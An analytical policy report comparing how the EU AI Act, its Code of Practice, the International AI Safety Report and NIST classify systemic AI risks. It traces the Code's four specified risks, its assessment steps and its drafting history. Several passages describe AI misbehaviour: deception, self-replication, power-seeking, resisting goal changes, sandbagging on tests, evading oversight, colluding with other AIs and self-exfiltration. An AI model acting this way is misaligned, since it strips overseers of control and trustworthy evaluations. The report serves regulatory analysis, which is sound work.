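**Propagation at scale across the value chain.** The value chain includes the companies that build products on a model. A flaw or dangerous ability in the model can reach all of those products at once. The risk only has to be capable of spreading this way, so a provider can't wait for it to spread before acting. Hacker and colleagues contrast this vertical spread with the horizontal spread among users that the Digital Services Act addresses. This condition is closest to the financial meaning of systemic risk, though bank failures also spread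 between peer institutions, while the AI Act's value chain runs from supplier to customer.

### How the International AI Safety Report and NIST use the term

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines systemic risks in a footnote as those that "result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI", and notes there that the AI Act uses the term differently. The report's other two groups are malicious use and malfunctions, so it sorts risks by how the harm comes about. Systemic harm can occur even if everyone uses a working product as intended, for example when companies replace junior writers with AI.

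The systemic group in the 2026 edition covers labour markets and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had a longer list that also included market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of that edition, also mentions a global divide in AI research and development. The 2025 heading "Market concentration and single points of failure" is close to the financial meaning of systemic risk, since many organisations could fail together if they all depended on the same model.

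NIST puts only three of its twelve risks in the "ecosystem / societal" group: data privacy, environmental impacts and intellectual property. Elsewhere in the profile, it describes ecosystem-level risks as those that go beyond a single system or organisation, and gives two main examples. One is AI's effect on labour markets, access to opportunity and the creative economies, which is not among the twelve risks. The other is "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model for decisions such as hiring or lending and so become prone to the same failures. The closest of the twelve risks is "Harmful Bias or Homogenization", and NIST mentions single points of failure when discussing it, but lists it under technical risks in the footnote. The "ecosystem / societal" group therefore omits some of the society-wide risks that NIST describes.

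### Eight risks in three schemes

The table shows where eight risks fall in each document's scheme. The first column of results uses the Code's four specified systemic risks because the Act has no list of its own. "Possible" means that the risk is not one of the four but might still qualify under one of the broader types of harm that signatories have to consider.

| Risk | AI Act and Code of Practice | International AI Safety Report 2026 | NIST AI 600-1 |
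|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use (biological and chemical only) | Misuse by humans |
| Cyberattack | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use | Misuse by humans |
| Loss of control | Specified systemic risk | Malfunction | Absent |
| Manipulation | Specified systemic risk | Malicious use | Misuse by humans (nearest category: "Information Integrity") |
| Job loss | Possible, as a risk to society as a whole | Systemic risk | Not one of the twelve; an example of an ecosystem-level risk |
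| Discrimination | Possible, as a risk to fundamental rights | Out of scope | Technical or model risk |
| Privacy | Possible, as a risk to fundamental rights | Out of scope (systemic in 2025) | All three groups |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Possible, as a risk to fundamental rights | Malicious use | Misuse by humans |

None of the Code's four risks is in the systemic group of either of the other documents. A cyberattack is a systemic risk under the Act because an advanced model could make attacks much more damaging. The International AI Safety Report classifies it as malicious use because an attacker intends the harm. The two classifications are compatible because the Act's depends on the scale of the danger and its link to advanced models, while the report's depends on the cause.

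Conversely, Bengio and colleagues treat job loss as systemic, but it is not among the Code's four systemic risks. It could plausibly meet all three of the Act's conditions: more capable models can presumably do more people's jobs, mass unemployment would certainly affect the market, and the effect would spread through the products that companies build on a model. Uuk and colleagues, who adopted the Act's definition, included labour-market disruption in their "Economy" category. So the Act's wording alone doesn't explain why the Code omits job loss.

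Even documents that share authors use "systemic risk" differently. Carina Prunkl and Atoosa Kasirzadeh both worked on the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues and on the 2026 report, and Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the critique with Hacker and Edwards. They presumably know the definitions differ and use whichever one suits the document.

### Hard cases

Suppose thousands of employers use a cheap, fairly old language model to sort job applications, and it consistently marks down older applicants. A specialist in financial risk would recognise the pattern, because many institutions are failing together for the same reason. It also matches NIST's description of a monoculture. It fits Bengio and colleagues' definition less well because, although the deployment is widespread, they also specify "highly capable" AI in a footnote.

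The model would probably not pose a systemic risk under the Act, because the harm comes from its popularity, not from advanced capabilities. But Article 51 also allows the Commission to designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models, and Carey notes that the criteria include having 10,000 registered business users. The Commission might therefore be able to designate the model because so many companies use it. The provider would then have to assess systemic risks, but because Article 3(65) still ties these to high-impact capabilities, it could reasonably report that it found none.

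Hacker and colleagues argue that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk under the current law. In the evidence they review, training with human or AI feedback reduces some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They add that people use the most advanced models more widely and trust them more. But this part of the argument is about reach, and a weak model could do the same damage if it were popular, so it is a better reason to change the definition than to think that discrimination already meets it.

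The Act deals with the hiring example in another way. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) distinguishes models with systemic risk from "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines mainly by their intended use, including in employment. Duties for high-risk systems could therefore apply to the hiring software even if the underlying model has no systemic risk. Most general chatbots fall outside the high-risk uses, so these duties wouldn't usually apply to one that gives millions of people bad advice. Carey uses the term "blind spot" for this gap, in which a product can spread a model's systemic risk while facing little regulation itself.

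Fake intimate images raise the same difficulty. Hacker and colleagues mention that people have used image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real people. If these models make such pictures about as well as the best ones, the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, no matter how many people it hurts.

Data privacy is a different sort of hard case. NIST doesn't explain why the risk belongs in all three groups, though its description of the risk suggests an answer. A model may leak personal details that it memorised in training, which is a technical failure. An attacker may deliberately extract them, which is misuse. Developers also collect personal data on a huge scale, often without disclosing the sources, which affects society's expectations of privacy. "Data privacy" names what is harmed, while the three groups describe how the harm happens. NIST acknowledges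 that it named some of its risks after what they threaten and others after where they come from.

Some biological models may also fall outside the Act's systemic-risk class because they are too specialized. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a model that generates proteins. ESM3 meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, but only general-purpose models can be in the class, and it is unclear whether a protein model has the "significant generality" that the Act requires. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of many kinds of molecules as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt them to many tasks. NIST calls biological design tools "highly specialized" but still discusses them under CBRN risks. A model could therefore increase the danger of biological weapons, one of the Code's four risks, without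 its developer having any duty under Article 55.

### Whether the differences matter

A sceptic could say that governments and researchers have come to share a vocabulary but not a classification. Two officials who agree that systemic risks need urgent attention may have different risks in mind, with one thinking of engineered viruses and the other of job losses among copywriters. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a "convergence problem", in which different disciplines legitimately model systemic risks in incompatible ways and regulators have no principled way to choose among them.

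Carey goes further, arguing that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what AI models will do, and that its thresholds give no indication of which risks the law is meant to prevent. The Act leaves the choice of risks to the Code, and the companies whose models create them helped draft it. Carey expects such companies to favour risks they can measure with technical tests. As evidence, he notes that the third draft moved fundamental rights to a list of other risks for potential consideration.

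This is partly right. Uuk and colleagues started from the same definition as the Code's drafters and ended up with 13 categories, so the definition leaves much room for choice. But it does limit that choice, as the trouble with hallucinations shows. Carey also says the computing threshold wrongly assumes that models below it cannot pose systemic risks, but Article 51 lets the Commission designate such models. He was writing about drafts, and the final Code does name four risks, though hardly any of its detail on them concerns fundamental rights.

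The categories serve different purposes. The International AI Safety Report classifies risks by how harm arises, because that affects what policymakers can do about it. Better testing may catch a malfunction, for example, but it won't help people who have lost their jobs. The EU AI Act needs a threshold because it has to determine which companies have extra duties. NIST offers its groups as one option for organisations managing their own risks. A cyberattack can therefore be both malicious use in the Report's terms and a systemic risk under the Act. The MIT Repository already uses one taxonomy for causes and another for types of harm.

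Matching categories across the documents works well for individual risks. For example, the Code's cyber offence corresponds to the International AI Safety Report's chapter on cyberattacks and to NIST's "Information Security". Matching works badly for groups of risks, because "systemic" means different things in different documents. Some risks also have no counterpart, since NIST's twelve risks don't include loss of control and the Code's four don't include job loss.

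Matching the names of risk categories across documents doesn't make the evidence interchangeable either. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that criminals already use general-purpose AI in their operations. This is good evidence that the danger is real, but a provider deciding whether its model poses a systemic risk under the Act also needs to know how much more the model helps an attacker than weaker models do.

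The Act combines the definition of systemic risk with the question of which companies must address it, and Hacker and colleagues propose separating the two. Their definition would drop the references to the most advanced models and the Union market, so it could cover harm from a weak but popular model. A separate rule could then limit the duties by computing power, test results or company size. That could satisfy the Code's chairs, who want the duties to fall on only a few providers. But the chairs also want those providers to deal only with risks specific to frontier models, and the proposal would not meet that request because a leading developer might also have to assess discrimination and hallucinations.

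## Specified systemic risks and what they set off

The AI Act leaves providers to work out which risks meet its definition of systemic risk. The Code's safety chapter (Samwald et al.) specifies four risks that do. A company that signs the chapter commits to assessing all four for every model it has in the systemic-risk class.

### The four definitions

Appendix 1.4 defines the risks as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** a model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials. It might make it significantly easier for malicious actors to get started, or significantly increase the harm they can do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it.
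- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to having its goals changed, and a model creating or improving other AI models on its own.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. As with CBRN, it might let in less skilled attackers or make attacks more damaging, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
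- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Long conversations are a particular concern, as is influence that people can't reasonably detect.

These definitions exclude a lot of harmful behaviour. A chatbot that helps someone break into an ex-partner's email is assisting a crime, but the attack is neither large-scale nor sophisticated. One that talks a pensioner out of her savings doesn't meet the Code's definition of harmful manipulation unless it does the same to a great many people. The CBRN definition does include accidents, such as one caused by a well-meaning researcher who follows a model's bad advice on handling a pathogen.

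For CBRN and cyber offence, a company has to assess how much more an attacker can do with the model than without it. That assessment depends on the word "significantly", which the Code does not quantify. Loss of control can happen without an attacker, so comparing people who have the model with people who don't would reveal little about it, and testers have to look at what the model itself does.

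### How any other risk gets onto a company's list

Under Measure 2.1, the four specified risks go straight onto the list of risks that a signatory has to analyse. Any other risk has to pass through three steps:

1. The signatory compiles a list of risks that could come from its model and might be systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives five types to work from, which match the five kinds of harm in the Act's definition, from public health to society as a whole.
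2. It analyses the nature of each risk, using Appendix 1.2, and the sources of the risk, using Appendix 1.3.
3. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

In the first step, signatories have to draw on a long list of examples, including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, discrimination, economic security and child sexual abuse material. They also have to consider incidents and near misses, what they know about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the AI Act's panel of scientific experts.

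In the second step, Appendix 1.2 separates essential characteristics from contributing ones. The essential characteristics are the three conditions in Article 3(65), on capabilities, market impact and spread. The six contributing characteristics cover risks that grow with a model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, trigger other risks, are hard to reverse, or allow a few actors to do disproportionate harm.

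The third step has no formula. Presumably a risk must have all three essential characteristics, since the Act requires them, while the other six are only factors to weigh in the judgement.

Suppose a company worries that its chatbot makes some users' delusions worse. Public mental health is among the examples, so the company ought to consider this risk. The harm grows with the number of users, which counts towards classing it as systemic. But the company might drop the risk, arguing that weaker chatbots can do the same thing and so it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Another company might keep the risk on its list because it thinks a more capable model is more convincing and keeps people talking for longer. Both positions seem defensible, but only the second company has to evaluate the risk and set criteria for accepting it.

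The AI Office can see some of this reasoning. A signatory has to describe its identification process in a report to the Office and keep a record of its key decisions in case the Office asks for it. But it doesn't expressly have to explain why it rejected each risk, so it could dismiss a risk such as discrimination in very few words.

The main effect of naming the four risks is to remove this choice. Even a company whose model is very poor at hacking must analyse cyber offence before it can conclude that the risk is acceptable.

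Signatories also have to define measurable risk tiers for each of the four specified risks, whereas for other systemic risks they can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. Otherwise, a company that identifies a systemic risk to privacy, for example, has to take it through the same steps as cyber offence.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 contains three more lists, which cover sources of risk rather than risks. Each source might lead to a systemic risk, alone or in combination with others.

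| Kind of source | What it describes | Number of entries | Examples that bear on cyber offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What a model can do | 14 | Offensive cyber skills, long-term planning, using tools, evading oversight |
| Propensities | What a model tends to do | 10 | Using its capabilities in harmful ways, disregard for the law, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources | What a model's configuration and surroundings make possible | 13 | Access to computing power, guardrails that attackers can remove, number of users, the balance between attack and defence |

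Hacking appears among both the sources of risk and the four risks. "Offensive cyber capabilities" is a source, while cyber offence is the risk that someone carries out large-scale attacks with a model's help. A model with excellent hacking skills poses little such risk on an isolated computer that only a few researchers can use. If the company publishes the same model for anyone to download, with safeguards that users can remove, its capabilities stay the same but its affordances change, and the risk is much greater.

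One source can also contribute to several risks. Long-term planning could help a model run a cyberattack or escape human control. Many of the possible causes in the definition of loss of control, including self-replication, deception and power-seeking, come from these lists.

Discriminatory bias and hallucination are on the Code's list of propensities, but neither is a specified systemic risk. A signatory has to consider them as possible causes of a systemic risk, which is a much weaker requirement than assessing discrimination in its own right. Counting words in the Code would therefore mislead readers about what companies have to assess.

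The lists still help decide whether an unspecified risk is systemic, and they give testers things to measure for every risk on the company's list. They don't completely separate sources from risks. One of the "capabilities" is anything a model can do that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights, which describes a harm without specifying the ability that would cause it.

### Cyber offence from framework to monitoring

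Imagine that a signatory wants to release a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. For cyber offence alone, it has to produce the following:

| Step | Measures | What the signatory produces |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | 1.1–1.4 | A company policy with risk tiers, planned safeguards and forecasts |
| Scenarios | 2.2 | Accounts of how the model could lead to a large-scale attack |
| Information gathering | 3.1 | Evidence from outside the model, such as past incidents |
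| Model evaluation | 3.2 | Test results, normally from outsiders as well as staff |
| Risk modelling | 3.3 | An analysis of the paths from the model to the harm |
| Risk estimation | 3.4 | An estimate of probability and severity |
| Acceptance decision | 4.1–4.2 | A reasoned decision on whether to go ahead |
| Safety mitigations | 5.1 | Safeguards on what the model does and who can use it |
| Security mitigations | 6.1–6.2 | A security goal and protection against theft |
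| Model Report | 7.1–7.7 | A report to the AI Office justifying the decision |
| Monitoring and incidents | 3.5, 9.1–9.4 | Evidence from real use, and reports of serious incidents |

The Safety and Security Framework applies to the whole company, which can write much of it before work on a new model starts. The company has to finalise it within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Framework sets points during development, such as a certain amount of training computation, at which the company runs quicker and lighter tests. The company has to run the full process at least once before release.

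The company then writes scenarios, one of which might involve a gang with modest technical skills using the model to find an unknown flaw in software that hundreds of hospitals run, then attacking them all at once. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate". To judge how realistic the scenario is, the company could look up past attacks on hospitals, interview security experts, and check whether attackers could already get the same help from rival models.

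Model evaluation has the most detailed rules. A test might ask the model to find and exploit a flaw planted in software, or compare how well people do with and without the model (a human uplift study). Tests have to be at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as going beyond what providers accept as best practice, so a company can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use it too.

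To bring out what the model can do, testers need to match the skill and effort of the relevant attackers and reduce the chance that the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. They should have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Independent outsiders have to run evaluations too. A company can go without them if it searches early but finds no one qualified, though it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its decision. The AI Office has been working out who counts as qualified, and reported the results of a workshop on the subject in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Another workshop, planned for January 2027, will consider "embedded" evaluators, who would have employee-like access to a company's models,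 staff and documents for an extended period. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the questions include which systemic risks suit this approach and when a company could delay or redact what the evaluators publish.

Risk modelling connects the test results to the scenario. In the hospital example, the gang has to find the flaw, write working attack code, get into the networks and spread the attack. If the model helps only with finding the flaw, the gang may still fail. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It may express this as a probability distribution, a range of damage in euros or just a single word such as "moderate".

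This freedom makes it hard to compare companies. The best evidence concerns biological risk. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, found that providers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also found that evaluations less consistently consider special arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which can change a model's risk. The same is probably true of cyber offence, because the same measures apply and a company might well give vetted security researchers a less restricted model. So the Code is much firmer about which four risks companies assess than about how they assess them.

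### Tiers and the decision to release

The company decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with its risk tiers, which have to be measurable and based mainly on capabilities. For cyber offence, a low tier might be finding known kinds of flaw in small programs, and a high one might be breaking into well-defended networks without human help. At least one tier has to be above anything the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one.

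The Framework describes the safeguards that each tier would require. It must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The company must state its assumptions and, after release, use its best efforts to collect information that would improve the forecast. If a model is likely to reach the next tier in six months but the necessary safeguards would take a year to build, both the company and the AI Office should be able to see the problem in advance.

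Tiers suit hacking fairly well, because a model either breaks into a test system or it doesn't. They are much harder to apply to harmful manipulation. An experiment can measure whether a model changes people's minds in conversation, but it is hard to infer the risk to whole populations from that. A company that found tiers unsuitable for some other systemic risk could choose different criteria, but it can't do so for harmful manipulation. For loss of control, tiers based on capabilities alone could mislead, because a very capable model may be quite safe if it has no tendency to resist its operators. The Code does let companies add propensities and risk estimates to their tiers.

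The decision also has to include a safety margin, but the Code doesn't set its size. The margin allows for tests that missed something, capabilities that improve later, and safeguards that users get around.

If the risk is acceptable, the company can proceed. If not, it has to take the necessary steps, such as holding the model back, restricting access, or withdrawing it from the market, then add safeguards and reassess the risk. The rule applies to developing and using a model as well as releasing it, so it also covers a dangerous model that the company keeps in-house.

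The company writes the acceptance criteria and applies them itself. It has to justify them to the AI Office, but it doesn't need the Office's approval before release. This is probably the weakest point in the process, since the company that decides whether a risk is acceptable would also lose money by delaying the release.

### Safeguards

Safety mitigations affect what people can do with the model. For cyber offence, the company might train it to refuse requests for attack code, filter its output, or at first give access only to vetted users. These safeguards have to be reasonably resistant to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and to people retraining the model to remove them. The Code also encourages methods that make a model less dangerous without removing useful abilities. Its example is from biology, but the problem is at least as hard in cybersecurity, where defenders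 need to find the same flaws as attackers.

Security mitigations protect the model from theft, since a thief could remove the other safeguards. The company has to name the attackers it is defending against, including insiders and groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. The Code doesn't name hostile governments, but companies have to consider "other expected threat actors". AI models count as possible insiders because a model might try to copy itself to outside systems. These requirements don't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

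Unlike the evaluations, these protections are the same for cyber offence, CBRN and every other risk. The staff responsible aren't divided by risk either. Under one arrangement that satisfies the Code, executives in charge of research or products manage the risks, a separate executive with no research or product responsibilities monitors them, and a board committee oversees the process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules and adds a detailed checklist, partly by comparison with other safety-critical industries.

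### The Model Report and what follows release

The company brings the results together in the Model Report for the AI Office. It must justify in detail why it accepts the risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks at full capability. For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

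The report is due by the time of release. A company acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days late, but must promptly supply an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding. Companies publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove sensitive material.

After release, the company looks for signs that it misjudged the risk. For cyber offence, it might study user logs, pay people for reporting flaws, or search malware and online forums for traces of its model. It also has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

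Companies may have to write a new Model Report when new evidence emerges, for instance if users connect the model to tools that make it much better at hacking. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

If the model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days from learning of the model's involvement to make an initial report. It has two days if the result is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to trigger these deadlines. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and the final report is due within 60 days after that.

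The incident-reporting rules don't depend on the four specified risks. A death triggers a report within ten days, and serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights triggers one within 15 days. A company could therefore decide that harm to users' mental health isn't a systemic risk, skip the assessment, and still have to report a death. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face reportable but may not cover future ones.

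Companies can skip parts of this work, including outside evaluations, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no materially different risk scenario or other reason to think the risk has grown. Companies make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for CBRN but not for cyber offence. If the earlier model came out before the Code, it doesn't need to have gone through the process. The company only has to know enough about it and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

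### The Taskforce, the scientific panel and possible changes

The Code's signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce to help them apply the Code consistently. The European Commission says the AI Office chairs the taskforce. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how data on how people use a model after release can inform risk assessment. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider going ahead because competitors have already deployed potentially unsafe systems.

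A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a rival's model already helps criminals attack hospitals, a second model with the same skills may add little danger. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. The clauses also fit poorly with the Code, which lets a company proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, with no exception for what competitors do. The provision on similarly safe models doesn't support them either, because the company must compare its model with one it has grounds to consider safe. A company could still try to write marginal risk into its own acceptance criteria. The AI Office told the meeting that companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

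The AI Act's scientific panel, whose experts took up their posts in June 2026, discussed the scope of its first work at a meeting on 23 November. The topics were evaluations, cyber risk, CBRN, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* also reports that the panel contributed to questions the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The regulator's advisers are thus organising their work largely around the Code's four risks. The addition of socio-technical risks suggests a somewhat wider interest, though the Commission doesn't explain the term.

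The list hasn't changed. In September 2026 the Commission's page on the Code still carried the text of July 2025, and the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), an account of a meeting that November, mentions no revision. Even without a revision, the panel could affect what companies assess, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to take into account relevant information from the panel when they look for risks beyond the four. If its experts warned about a fifth danger, signatories would have to consider it but could still conclude that it wasn't systemic.

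## How the Code's list went from six risks to four

The first draft of the Code of Practice, from November 2024, had six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic. The final version, from July 2025, has four. The drafters made the automation of AI research part of the loss-of-control risk, so companies still have to assess most of it. They moved large-scale discrimination to a list of examples, which allows a company to conclude that it isn't a systemic risk. Civil-society groups and some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the Code was neglecting fundamental rights, while some companies complained that the Code went too far.

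### Four versions of the list

The chairs and vice-chairs revised the text after each round of comments. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the opening statement of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The table compares the European Commission's first draft; the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024); the third draft, which the European Commission published on 11 March 2025; and the final safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

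"Mandatory" means every signatory with a systemic-risk model would have to assess the risk. "Secondary" means the risk was on a list of other risks to consider.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
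| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Secondary | Secondary |
| Privacy | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
| Major accidents | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
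| Human agency | Secondary | Secondary | Absent | Absent |
| Non-human welfare | Absent | Secondary | Secondary | Secondary |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Absent | Secondary |

The drafters seem to have expected the mandatory list to grow. In the first draft, they asked which risks to add to it first, and what to do about AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. They eventually put those images on the secondary list and added nothing to the mandatory one.

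Signatories' duties regarding the secondary list also changed. Under the first draft, they "may identify" further systemic risks, so they could ignore the list. In the second, they committed to considering the risks on it. In the third, the list contained risks "for potential consideration", which signatories would take into account "as appropriate". Under the final Code, they "will draw upon" the examples when they compile their own list of possible systemic risks. This duty is stronger than the one in the first draft but weaker than the one attached to the mandatory list.

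The second draft gives the most information about how the drafters chose the risks. It lists the considerations they used. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk and others from the nature of the harm, such as how fast it spreads. Three were practical: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether model providers could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to assess at least part of it. The drafters' examples of such frameworks were the G7 code, the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, an interim report from a United Nations advisory body, and a paper by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

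The final Code refers only to unnamed "international approaches", so this passage is the clearest public evidence of which approaches the drafters meant. It shows that they checked their choices against these documents, but not that they adopted any particular risk from them. The examples do not include the MIT Repository or the taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues.

The drafts also show when two ideas that may have come from Uuk and colleagues entered the Code. Non-human welfare first appears in December 2024, about a month after their taxonomy came out, which is consistent with the drafters having read it. Concentration of power first appears in the final version, after several more months of comments, so many other people could have suggested it.

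### Where the two missing risks went

In the first draft, the drafters worried mainly that using models to automate AI research "could greatly increase the pace of AI development", with unpredictable results. In December they made automated research part of "loss of human oversight". In March they went back to the name "loss of control" because stakeholders found it clearer. The final definition of loss of control includes a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as a possible cause. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk.

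The final Code retains most of the first draft's coverage of automated research, but no longer treats faster progress as a risk in itself. Suppose a company's models do most of its research and double its rate of progress, while its staff can still direct the models and shut them down. The first draft would have required the company to assess this acceleration as a systemic risk. The final Code requires it to consider automated research as a way people might lose control. The company doesn't have to assess whether faster progress would be dangerous for other reasons, such as leaving regulators too little time to respond.

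Discrimination was cut back much more. The first draft had a single line on large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft kept the risk mandatory and explained it with the example of a model whose biases spread to the many products built on it. It excluded intentional misuse and the lawful exercise of free expression. Although the category was by then fairly developed, the drafters removed it from the mandatory list three months later.

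Discrimination still appears in three places in the final Code. Non-discrimination is among the examples on the secondary list, and discriminatory bias is one of the model tendencies that can give rise to a systemic risk. The definition of harmful manipulation also mentions exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, such as religion or ethnicity. A signatory therefore has to assess whether its model could help someone manipulate a religious minority on a large scale, but may not have to assess whether the model would rank that minority's job applications lower.

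The drafters also rewrote the definition of manipulation. The first version included disinformation, loss of trust in the media and "oversimplification of knowledge". In March they narrowed it to distorting people's behaviour so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, with significant harm on a large scale. They referred to the Commission's guidelines on the AI practices that the Act bans, which include using manipulative techniques to distort behaviour. That ban is a likely source for part of the final Code's phrase "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", which has no counterpart in Recital 110 or the lists of 2023. The final version adds beliefs and restores the mention of democratic processes, but drops an express reference to large-scale fraud.

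### The argument that the Code weakened the Act

The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, published the fullest criticism of the third draft, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a week after the draft came out. *AI model providers see EU legislators raise 'great concern'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission on 25 March to object. The first signatory was Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators (Fortune, 2025). The 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19, Avaaz, The Future Society, CDT and others later signed an open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025).

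Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers harm to fundamental rights.
2. Companies will do less about a risk on a secondary list than about one on the mandatory list.
3. A code of practice should help companies comply with the Act, not reduce what the Act expects of them.
4. By moving fundamental rights to the secondary list, the drafters therefore weakened the Act.

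The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, and Recital 110 mentions discrimination and privacy. CDT points out that the serious incidents companies must report include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 41 lets the Commission write its own rules if it thinks a technical standard neglects these rights, and CDT finds it perplexing that the same neglect would be acceptable in a code.

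But the definition can include a type of harm without making every example of it a systemic risk. It also includes public health and public security, and the drafters put major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure on the same secondary list. The definition also requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and most of the disagreement is about that condition.

**Companies do less work on risks on the secondary list.** This is the best-supported premise. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to define risk tiers only for the mandatory risks, including a tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. CDT regarded these unacceptable-risk tiers as red lines that could force a company to withhold a model. Without a required tier for discrimination, a company could choose a vaguer test. Independent assessors would also examine only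 the risks that the company had selected, so outsiders might not notice that it had left one out. *Civil society's urgent warning* added that a company could refuse to give its business customers information about risks it had not selected.

The Code should not reduce what the Act expects, but the critics overstated how far the draft had done so. In ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), the politicians described the assessment of various risks to fundamental rights and democracy as "now suddenly entirely voluntary" and accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text". CDT likewise described the draft as "leaving it to industry to decide to what extent they assess those risks".

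Under the third draft, a company had to assess any other systemic risk if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* quotes the drafters' note as evidence that the second category had become optional, but the quoted sentence is about risk tiers and doesn't make the assessment optional. Still, each company would have decided for itself whether it met the conditions, so one that didn't want to assess discrimination could probably have found a reason not to.

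The Code also could not change the Act. The drafters wrote in a recital to the third draft that gaps in the Code do not relieve companies of their duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the draft weakened the Act, it did so in practice, by giving companies an approved way to comply that involved less work on fundamental rights.

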